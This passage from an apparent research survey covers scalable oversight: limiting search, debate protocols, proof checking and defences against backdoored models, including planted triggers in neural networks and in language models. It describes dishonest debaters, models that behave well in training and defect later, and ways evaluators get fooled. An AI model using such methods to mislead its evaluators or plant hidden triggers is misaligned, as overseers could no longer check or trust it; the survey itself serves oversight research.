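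The evaluator could instead limit the optimizer's search. Suppose the values of sound options follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, and the evaluator scores them correctly. One option in a million is deceptive, and any deceptive option outscores every sound one. The optimizer draws some options at random and submits the one with the highest score.

| Options drawn | Average value of the best sound option | Chance that the winner is deceptive | Expected value of the winner |
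|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.0001% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 0.01% | 22.4 |
| 1,000 | 26.2 | 0.1% | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.3 | 1% | 19.0 |
| 100,000 | 31.9 | 9.5% | −66 |

Here the best number of options to draw is about 1,400. Drawing more improves the best sound option only slightly, while the chance of deception grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. But the limit works only if the optimizer draws at random. An optimizer that follows the slope of the score might reach a deceptive option after examining far fewer than 1,400.

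Another way to limit the search is *quantilizing*, or choosing at random from the highest-scoring fraction of some base distribution. Choosing from the top 0.1% makes deceptive options at most 1,000 times as common as before, so q is at most 0.1%. With the same numbers, the expected value is about 25.8. This guarantee depends on how rare deceptive options are in the base distribution. If one option in a thousand were deceptive, the entire top 0.1% could be.

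### Removing the motive to fool the evaluator

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) argue that developers shouldn't build agents that search for plans an evaluator will rate highly. Suppose an agent's only goal is to find the plan with the highest predicted output of diamonds. If it has ten possible actions at each of 30 steps, it has 10³⁰ plans to choose from. The evaluator will probably rate some of them highly by mistake, and the agent's goal gives it an incentive to find those plans. Statistical corrections don't solve this, because a wide search will also find flaws in the correction.

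Turner and Baker compare two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. At first they behave alike. But if both become extremely intelligent, the one who wants high ratings will look for flaws in his mother's judgement to exploit, perhaps with an argument so persuasive that she gives him a perfect rating for doing no work. The child who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such an argument.

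They think simpler goals don't help much, since an agent could just as easily exploit ratings of how well it plants flowers. They don't expect much from accepting any plan rated above a threshold either, because many bad plans may pass. They also question whether quantilizing has a suitable base distribution. If the agent draws plans uniformly at random, the highest-rated ones may still be mostly bad.

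In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. Turner would instead try to make the agent value diamonds directly. In a follow-up essay, Turner argues that such an agent would avoid any line of thought it predicts will end with it fooling itself, because fooling itself would mean fewer diamonds. The agent would anticipate bad inputs without identifying them, much like the evaluator that stops the search at 1,400 options.

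Critics doubted that this would solve the problem. If the trainers accidentally reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures and search for better ways to make them. It would then exploit the trainers' mistake without wanting to fool an evaluator. Turner replied that values needn't be perfect, since someone who prefers pink diamonds and someone who prefers white ones would both make diamonds. That seems right for small differences in taste, but an agent that values pictures might make no diamonds at all.

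Some critics also argued that even a limited search can be dangerous. People consider only a few plans at a time, yet many fall for scams and cults. An AI system as capable as a whole society might also have to search as much as a society does. Others worried that developers who give up strong search would lose to competitors who don't. Turner objects to making a high rating the agent's goal, not to planning in general or to comparing a few plans and choosing the best.

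Changing the agent's goal removes one reason to look for the evaluator's errors, but selection can find them without any motive, as it did when the optimizer submitted the best of 100,000 random options. Training can do the same by adjusting a network to earn higher ratings. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers exploitation more likely when the evaluator's output directly provides the training signal, and less likely when the system's goal is largely independent of that output.

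Turner's advice also applies only to people who design the optimizer. A bank that buys a loan model, for example, can't choose the supplier's goals. Turner concedes that an agent with good values would still be vulnerable to inputs that someone else designed to fool it.

### An evaluator that knows what the optimizer knows

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has explored a way to keep the benefits of strong search, in which the evaluator would learn everything the optimizer knows that is relevant to its choices. He calls this task *informed oversight*. Under a related idea, *ascription universality*, a question-answering system's answers would take account of anything we could reasonably say a computation believes.

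Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019) uses an imaginary device called Opt to study the problem. Opt takes a program that scores strings of n bits and returns the highest-scoring string, using as much computation as running the program n times. For 100-bit strings, that is 100 runs, while trying every string would take about 10³⁰.

A developer could build a powerful but unsafe system by using Opt twice:

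1. Use it to find a model that predicts data from many sensors, including a reward signal.
2. Use it to find a policy (a program that chooses actions) that earns a high reward in that model.

The policy might seek power in the real world as a means to more reward. Christiano hopes to use Opt to find a second policy that answers questions using everything the first policy knows, meaning roughly what an idealised Bayesian would believe after learning that the first policy earns a high reward. People make a crude version of this inference when they see a surprising move by Deep Blue and conclude that it must be good. The second policy would also have to know why the move is good. If the first policy made money by selling worthless factoring tickets, the evaluator could ask the second policy what each ticket was worth before buying.

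This would require two things that Christiano doesn't provide. One is a way to score answers so that Opt finds a policy that answers well, even when the people who write the scoring program don't know the right answers. The other is an argument that a suitable policy exists and is only slightly more complicated than the original. If it were much more complicated, developers who left it out could build equally capable systems with fewer resources. Christiano would like the relative overhead to shrink towards zero for complex systems, or at worst to stay within a constant factor.

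Christiano usually imagines training such a policy by *iterated amplification*, in which copies of one AI system help oversee the training of the next. With Opt, each new system would need a separate search. If each overseer's program were half as long as the one it oversees, the total resources needed would only double, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. But Christiano thought a solution was more likely to avoid amplification. It is also unclear how to use Opt efficiently for debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge.

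Opt would also break all the cryptography in the earlier examples. To invert a one-way function f at y, the evaluator could write a program that scores a string 1 if f maps it to y and 0 otherwise, and give that program to Opt. With Opt, the evaluator could factor the number on the ticket or find an input that triggers a backdoor.

To find such an input, though, the evaluator would need a program that recognises bad behaviour. It could then search for an input on which a policy behaves badly, and refuse to run the policy if it found one. A reader pointed out in the discussion that the evaluator couldn't use Opt to search directly for a policy with no such inputs, because scoring each candidate would require another search, and Opt can't run inside the program it is searching over. Another reader worried that a deceptive policy might behave well whenever someone could test it. Christiano hoped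 to get most of the program that recognises bad behaviour from Opt as well, but that again requires a way to reward correct answers. He thought the whole problem might prove impossible, and that a clear argument for why would also be a worthwhile result.

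## Checking answers and repairing models without finding the flaw

An evaluator can check an optimizer's answer without knowing what the optimizer knows if it can make the optimizer show its work. Suppose the seller of a factoring ticket has to hand over the two primes. The evaluator can quickly tell whether the ticket pays by multiplying them and comparing the product with the number on the ticket. An evaluator that has to use a suspect model may also be able to repair the model's answers without finding the flaw.

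### Questioning a stronger prover

Many true claims have no known short proof. If someone claims that a formula with 100 variables has exactly 10²⁰ satisfying settings, for example, listing them all would be hopeless. But a verifier can check the count with an interactive proof, the technique behind the PSPACE test for weather forecasters. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan discovered how to do this in 1990. The small formula that illustrated Cooper's theorem,

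(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

has two satisfying settings. A prover can convince a verifier of this as follows:

1. Both sides turn the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false: P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x + xz)(1 − yz). P is 1 for a satisfying setting and 0 for any other, so its sum over all eight settings is the number of satisfying ones.
2. The prover adds up P over the values of y and z, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, 1 + x − x². The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 each time, and confirms that the total is 2.
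3. The verifier picks a random whole number up to a million, such as 5, and fixes x at that number. The prover must now justify the value of its polynomial there, which is −19.
4. They do the same for y and then for z. Once every variable has a number, the verifier computes P itself and compares.

A prover that falsely claims there are three settings must send a different polynomial, such as 1 + 2x − x², whose value at 5 is −14. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree on at most two numbers, so when the verifier picks a number at random, the prover almost always has another false claim to defend. Over three rounds, its chance of escaping detection is at most six in a million. With 100 variables, the prover may have to add up 2^100 terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds of short calculations. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE.

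The method does not work when the standard is a person's judgement instead of a formula. In the last step, the verifier evaluated the formula at numbers like 5, which mean neither true nor false. People can judge whether a step in an argument is correct, but they cannot evaluate their own judgement at a number like 5.

### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which the judge answers only ordinary questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

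Suppose the proposer claims that a computation of 2^100 steps ends with the answer 1, and the challenger disagrees. The proposer writes down the contents of the computer's memory at the halfway point. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and the challenger picks that half. They keep halving, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that if both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Without a debate, such a judge could check answers only to NP problems.

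*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two systems debate before a human judge whether a large change to a program is correct. They narrow the dispute to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

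In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a classifier that saw only 6 pixels of a picture of a digit. It was 59.4% accurate without a debate and 88.9% accurate when two competing programs chose the pixels. But this judge lacked information more than computing power. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a similar criticism of later experiments with language models, where most positive findings come from judges who couldn't see the reference material. A debater can help such a judge by quoting from the hidden text, but quoting wouldn't help a judge who has the text and can't work out what it implies.

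### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption matters in practice. When they tested debates between people, many about physics problems, the dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error.

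They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number like the one on the factoring ticket. The honest debater says the number is composite and cites a fast test that establishes this without finding any factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, because it has no factor up to some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims about factors must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which, it could factor the number with about a thousand such answers. But it can only guess, and the chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 2^1000.

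The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument by insisting that the proof behind the fast test contains an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which every step anyone examines is correct.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that errors in its own proof would be much easier to find. The physics arguments worried them more. In these, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim supports its answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it has either reached something true or accumulated so many false premises that it can easily defend a false conclusion.

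Honest arguments can look just as fragile. In those that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides often differed so little about the final steps that the judge would have needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater.

They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

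### Debates that don't require finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) guarantees that the honest side can win with limited computing power, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This works for arguments of moderate length, but an AI system may contain knowledge whose full justification in human terms is far too long to write out.

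Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way to keep narrowing the dispute. In their *prover-estimator debate*:

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few sub-claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. The prover picks a sub-claim for the next round and commits to whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. In the last round, the judge settles the remaining sub-claim, and the prover gains or loses in proportion to the estimator's error. In earlier rounds, the payoff depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous ones.

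Suppose a dishonest prover splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Neither the prover nor the estimator knows which claim is false. The estimator therefore gives each claim a probability of 90%, and the prover will probably pick a true one, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim's interval into ten again, the error falls to 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing from its obfuscation.

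In general, the estimator only has to achieve outcome indistinguishability, with the prover as the tester. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every prover, some estimator can do this with not much more computing power than the prover. The computing power required still grows as 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims. The proof constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find it.

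A dishonest estimator can exploit this freedom. Suppose an honest prover's claim depends on ten sub-claims, all true. The estimator can give each a probability of 90% but insist that exactly one is false, which makes the main claim's probability zero. The prover can then point only to errors of 10 percentage points in the individual estimates, and the estimator can shrink these errors further in the next round.

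The protocol therefore requires stable arguments. An argument is *ρ-stable* if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because the answers for a quarter of the supporting studies would have to change to overturn the majority.

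An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d. A prover that is often wrong earns less, but only on average over many questions. Correct but unstable arguments lose, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. A later revision fixed it.

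Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) handle the same class of arguments with a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The proposer lists its sub-claims and labels each one true or false. The challenger can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors or pick a sub-claim at random for the next round. Suppose the proposer falsely claims that most studies support a drug and labels two-thirds of them as supportive. At least a sixth of all the studies must then be falsely labeled supportive, so a random pick from those labeled supportive has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false label.

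After d rounds, the challenger catches a lying proposer with probability at least 1/4^d. If every claim rests on 99 others and the debate has five rounds, the challenger needs about a thousand debates to catch one lie, while the full argument has nearly ten billion branches. The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can access human judgement only by asking people questions. Such a protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw, where ρ is the value for the most stable argument available. This largely confirms Barnes and Christiano's suspicion. If the only known argument for a conclusion is long and every step is essential, no debate of this kind can check it with only a few questions.

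These guarantees all assume that the judge gets the final question right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. It finds cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate eventually falls to the rate of wrong labels, but in debate it may never fall that far. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead gives a guarantee that depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

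A debate can also cause harm even when the verdict is correct. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the transcript of an honest debate can still reveal information that the debaters should have kept private.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, since one wrong step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and save debate for less precise claims.

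Mathematicians now use this kind of check on results from AI systems that can outperform them. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, which is the kind of mistake a proof checker catches. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from fixed rules, so the amount of computing power used to find the proof doesn't matter.

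But someone must first write the claim as a formal statement, and the checker doesn't test whether that statement means what its readers think. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A mathematician who forgets this when formalising a conjecture may get a valid proof of a different statement. An optimizer that searches for any proof the checker accepts is likely to find such mistakes. The evaluator still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. A laboratory that wants to know whether a molecule is safe can't use this method, because nobody has a formal definition of a safe molecule.

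### Explanations for surprising behaviour

Some claims about models are precise but hard to prove, such as "No input triggers a backdoor," which covers every possible input. Unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true claims of this type have no proof short enough to check efficiently.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a weaker standard than proof. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

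The formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A reversible circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and if C behaves randomly, each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about e^(−2^n), which is about 10^(−445) for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if C flips every bit, an input ending in n zeros always produces an output ending in n ones.

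According to the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, some efficient checker V takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is advice of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no advice at all.

The advice acts as an explanation of why the circuit has the property. If V also had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The follow-up post *Amplifying the Computational No Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

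The Alignment Research Center wants similar explanations for trained neural networks, whose error on their training data is also far too low to be chance. An evaluator that can read a model's weights could use such explanations to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in any sample. It could also flag an input when the model gives a familiar answer for a different reason than usual. In the drug example, this might expose a molecule that gets its high score from a quirk in the formulas.

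The conjecture would guarantee only that explanations exist, and finding them might still be infeasible. It also protects the evaluator only against random circuits. A dishonest supplier designs its circuit, so V might accept an explanation for one that lacks the property. The team has since worked on simpler networks. A talk on *Low probability estimation* presents the team's newer conjecture that anything random sampling can estimate can be estimated at least as well by reading the model's structure.

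### Repairing answers by asking other questions

The bank that bought a loan model had no efficient way to tell whether the model contained a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the bank may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method uses *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer to any particular question can be computed from the answers to random ones. A supplier can corrupt a model's answers to a few chosen questions, but if it corrupts the answers to many random ones, the bank will notice the loss of accuracy.

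Suppose the right output is a linear function of 100 measurements. The supplier's model is correct on 95% of inputs but badly wrong on x*, the input the bank cares about. The bank never asks the model about x*. It does the following instead:

1. It draws a random straight line through x* and picks two random points on the line, both on the same side of x*.
2. It asks the model about those two points. If the output is 16 at a distance of 3 from x* and 20 at a distance of 5, it rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the output at x* should be 10.
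3. It repeats this with 25 lines and takes the median result.

The model has a 5% chance of being wrong at each point, so each line has at most a 10% chance of giving a bad result. The median can be wrong only if at least 13 of the 25 lines give bad results, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

This works only if each point has the same distribution as a random input, and points picked evenly along the line do not. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 1/2^100 of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre. If x* is the centre, half of the evenly picked points would fall in this region, where the supplier could corrupt every answer without any visible loss of accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues worked out the correct distribution, which puts almost all the points far from x*.

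Extrapolating from far away magnifies small errors. If the two points lie at distances of 98 and 99, an error of 0.01 in the nearer output changes the estimate at x* by about 1. In general, errors grow in proportion to n, the number of measurements. The method needs no labelled examples, though, and the number of questions doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n examples. For a polynomial of degree k, the bank needs k + 1 points on each line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k. With n = 100 and k = 3, that factor is about 700 million, so the original model would have to be extremely precise.

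When the inputs are strings of bits, the bank can sometimes repair the whole model at once. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is even or odd. If every nonzero weight in the right function is large enough, the bank can find out which parities matter by running the suspect model through Goldreich and Levin's algorithm, which recovered the secret r in the one-way-function bet. The bank then estimates the weights of those parities from its own labelled examples and discards the suspect model.

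Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the supplier has almost no influence on the result. If the right function depends on only log₂ n of the n bits, this repair takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone.

The bank can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of examples, but it generally has to assume that the right answers have the required structure. The theorems also assume that inputs are evenly distributed, which loan applications are not. Some assumption about the distribution is necessary, because a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that if the inputs can follow any distribution, asking a model questions is no more useful than seeing random examples. Repairing a model would then take as much work as training a new one.

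A simpler defence adds noise when the model is used. In a version from the paper that introduced undetectable backdoors, the bank evaluates the model at many random points near an application and combines the answers. Two similar applications share most of their nearby points, so a slight alteration can't change the result much. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues note in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) that this works only for models that satisfy a smoothness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a supplier who wants a wrong answer for one applicant can corrupt the model at all the points near that application. In a large space of inputs, these points make up too small a share for the bank to notice any loss of accuracy.

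### Which classes of model are defendable

Christiano and colleagues give the defender a more modest task, which is to recognise a trigger when it arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
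4. The defender receives the full description of either f, with a random input, or f*, with the trigger. It must decide which pair it has.

A class is *defendable* if the defender almost always succeeds. If the defender has unlimited computing power, whether a class is defendable depends on its VC dimension d, as the amount of data needed for robust learning did. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to dε, so it can defend the class if ε is far below 1/d.

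The defender succeeds by learning the function again. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the suspect function. There is roughly an 80% chance that f and f* agree on all of them. The defender uses this sample to predict the answer for the input it was given, repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. The defender rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer. With d = 100 and ε equal to one in a million, the defender errs in at most about 0.15% of games.

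The prediction method in this general proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable for small enough ε.

Defence can take even less computation than learning. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has less than one chance in a million of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. Suppose f and f* are two such trees that differ on at most one input in 2^60. If they disagree at x*, they also disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 60. The leaf in f is almost certainly less than 30 deep, so the leaf in f* is more than 30 deep. The defender only has to run the tree once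 and reject the input if it reaches a leaf more than 30 deep.

For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, flips its output at an input x*, and obfuscates the program. Even a defender that knows x* can't tell whether the output there was flipped.

These results depend on the trigger being random. A supplier that sells a profile-cleaning service chooses its own trigger, and so does an optimizer searching for an input that the evaluator will misjudge. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but they require that the attacker not control the right answers or the distribution.

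Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not when it notices that training is over. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for that problem, because a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour. They see more promise in defences like the depth check, which examine how a model arrives at its answer, though they have few examples so far.

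## Does the advantage come from computing power or from a secret?

The results on inference, robust learning and backdoors all concern an evaluator that runs out of computing time, but its opponents have quite different advantages:

- The opponent may have an easier task. In the robust-learning problems, the learner had to find a hidden subspace or predict a pseudorandom function, while the attacker only had to erase one coordinate. It needed no key and hardly any computing power.
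- The opponent may hold a key. The bettor knew r before it published f(r), and the loan company knew its own signing key.
- The opponent may simply run for longer, like an optimizer that factors a number whose primes a third party has destroyed.

According to most of the cryptographic theorems, every polynomial-time algorithm without the key fails, including the optimizer's. Suppose the evaluator can take n² steps and the optimizer n¹⁰, and someone else has generated the tickets using a one-way function. The optimizer can't tell which tickets are worthless either, so it can't select them despite its extra computing power. It may still find flaws that the evaluator overlooked, such as the quirk in the drug formulas. But these theorems don't imply that such flaws exist, and an evaluator with as much computing time could look for them too.

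At a fixed size, a difference in running time can matter more. An optimizer that can run 2^60 steps can try every 60-bit key, while an evaluator limited to 2^40 steps can try only one in a million.

### Taking the secret out of the data

Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, examined what remains of one hardness result when the opponent starts without a secret. The evaluator holds n random data points from a population. An analyst asks it for averages over the whole population and chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The averages lie between −1 and 1, and every answer must be right to within 0.1. Earlier researchers had proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient evaluator can reliably answer more than about n² questions. But their analyst also chose the population, and used this power to hide keys in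 the data:

1. The population has 2,000n members, each with its own key. The evaluator sees only the keys of the members in its sample.
2. For each question, the analyst gives every member a value and encrypts it with that member's key. The right answer is the average of all the values, but the evaluator can read only those of its sample.
3. The evaluator therefore has to answer from its sample. Its answers gradually reveal who is in the sample, until the analyst can ask a question on which those members are unrepresentative.

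Nissim and colleagues object that an analyst who already knew the whole population would hardly need the evaluator's estimates. They split the opponent into two parties that can't communicate, one that picks the population and one that asks the questions. The limit of about n² questions still holds. Each data point now contains a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a value for any member, but not to decrypt it. The analyst learns the public key by asking about its bits one at a time, then continues as before.

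This analyst starts out knowing no more than the evaluator, but it creates a secret by encrypting values it knows. The attack therefore works for the same reason as the bet on a one-way function, since the opponent writes the questions in both cases.

The new attack relies on public-key cryptography, which requires a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Nissim and colleagues prove that every attack with this structure needs public-key cryptography, because such an attack would let two strangers agree on a secret key over a public line. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power can break any method of doing that, so no attack with this structure can defeat an evaluator with the same power. But an analyst who chooses the population can defeat even that evaluator if the data points are large enough, because the evaluator then lacks information.

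### A backdoor that an exact Bayesian would miss

An unlimited search would expose the hidden vector in the Fourier network, but Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that can survive such a search. Their networks satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a matrix of independent normal random numbers and outputs m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this matrix.
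2. The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither bring distant points very close together nor push close points far apart.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

The key z is a random list of n entries, each +1 or −1. The supplier draws each row of the matrix from the normal distribution, on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the m numbers, so it barely changes the final output. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a collision.

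Honestly generated matrices also have hidden collisions. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, there are 2^10,000 possible lists of signs. The chance that a particular list shrinks all 100 products to about 2^(−100) of their usual size is roughly 2^(−10,000), so we should expect about one list to do this, or many if we loosen the limit slightly.

The dishonest supplier produces each matrix with a probability proportional to its honest probability times the number of lists that fit it. If that number were the same for every matrix, planting a key would not change the distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies very little, so even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish backdoored networks from honest ones with an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

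In the example, this is about 0.1. If a bank starts with a 10% suspicion that its supplier planted a key, even an exact Bayesian would revise that figure by only about two percentage points on average. A test that needs little computation, summing the squares of the matrix's million entries, captures most of the available evidence. The sum averages 1,000,000 in an honest matrix and about 999,900 in a backdoored one, but it typically fluctuates by 1,400.

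So the bank lacks the information to tell whether the supplier holds a key, much as it would if the supplier had run a private test. Its difficulty in finding collisions comes instead from limited computing power. The weights determine every collision, so an unlimited search would find them in honest and backdoored networks alike. But if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm finds collisions nearly as close as the key holder's.

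*Backdoor strength* measures this gap. It is the smallest distance between the outputs of any two different inputs that an efficient algorithm can find, divided by the largest distance between outputs when the key holder adds z to an input. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an ability that others lack. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the strength is at least

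2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. The strength therefore grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. With 10,000 inputs, 100 outputs from the first layer and β = 1, it is about 10^27. With 1,000 outputs, the formula gives only 0.3, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The experiments mostly fall outside the range the theorem covers. One network compressed clothing images from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, a compression ratio of only about 3. In a separate test with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search algorithms found. Honest matrices of this size almost never contain such close collisions, so an unlimited search would expose the key. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it, but they have not proved this.

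Bogdanov and colleagues also conclude that a natural part of a neural network can carry cryptographic hardness even if nobody plants a key. Engineers already use random matrices to compress data because these matrices approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma). This partly answers the complaint that hardness results concern only contrived tasks. However, most networks train their first layer, and an ordinary classifier violates the second constraint by compressing its data again into a few class scores. For the clothing images, they had to train a network that outputs a long list of features instead.

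The key also gives its holder little control over which images the network confuses. The holder can only make it confuse an image with a copy that has a fixed pattern of noise added, and a good network should treat those two alike anyway. The key may be more useful for proving who trained a network. The owner can reveal z, and anyone can check that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for a list of zeros.

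### A secret cannot enter through the labels

This supplier must control the random numbers in the first layer. An outsider can't hide a comparable key by falsifying training labels, which Kaneko proves in three steps. Let V be the rule that determines which inputs trigger the backdoor. In the attacks the proof covers, V influences training only through the examples' labels.

1. The attacker labels a sample of inputs according to V and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model gives the malicious answer on most new triggers and on few other inputs.
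2. Checking whether the model gives the malicious answer is therefore a way to predict V on new inputs, so the training procedure is also a learning algorithm for V.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and predict V equally well.

The attacker can install V this way only if an efficient algorithm can learn it, and the defender can reconstruct any V that the attacker can install. A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, it can only have arrived through the labels.

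Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added up the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The input was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one position mattered. In the hard version, all the weights were random.

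With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognised the easy rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sides scored between 48% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker's models had memorised much of their training data for the hard rule, scoring 82% to 87% on it, but had not learned the rule.

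A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security. Kaneko expects gradient-based training to fail on the hard rule for much the same reason that statistical-query learners couldn't find the hidden subspace. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker and defender fail together when they use the same training method, but a defender with a better algorithm might still recover the weights.

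In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen phrases, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko increased the number of examples in steps of roughly three and recorded how many the attacker and defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy. Their typical results never differed by more than one step. Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave a similar result. The attacker's average accuracy ranged from 79% to 90% and the defender's from 80% to 88%.

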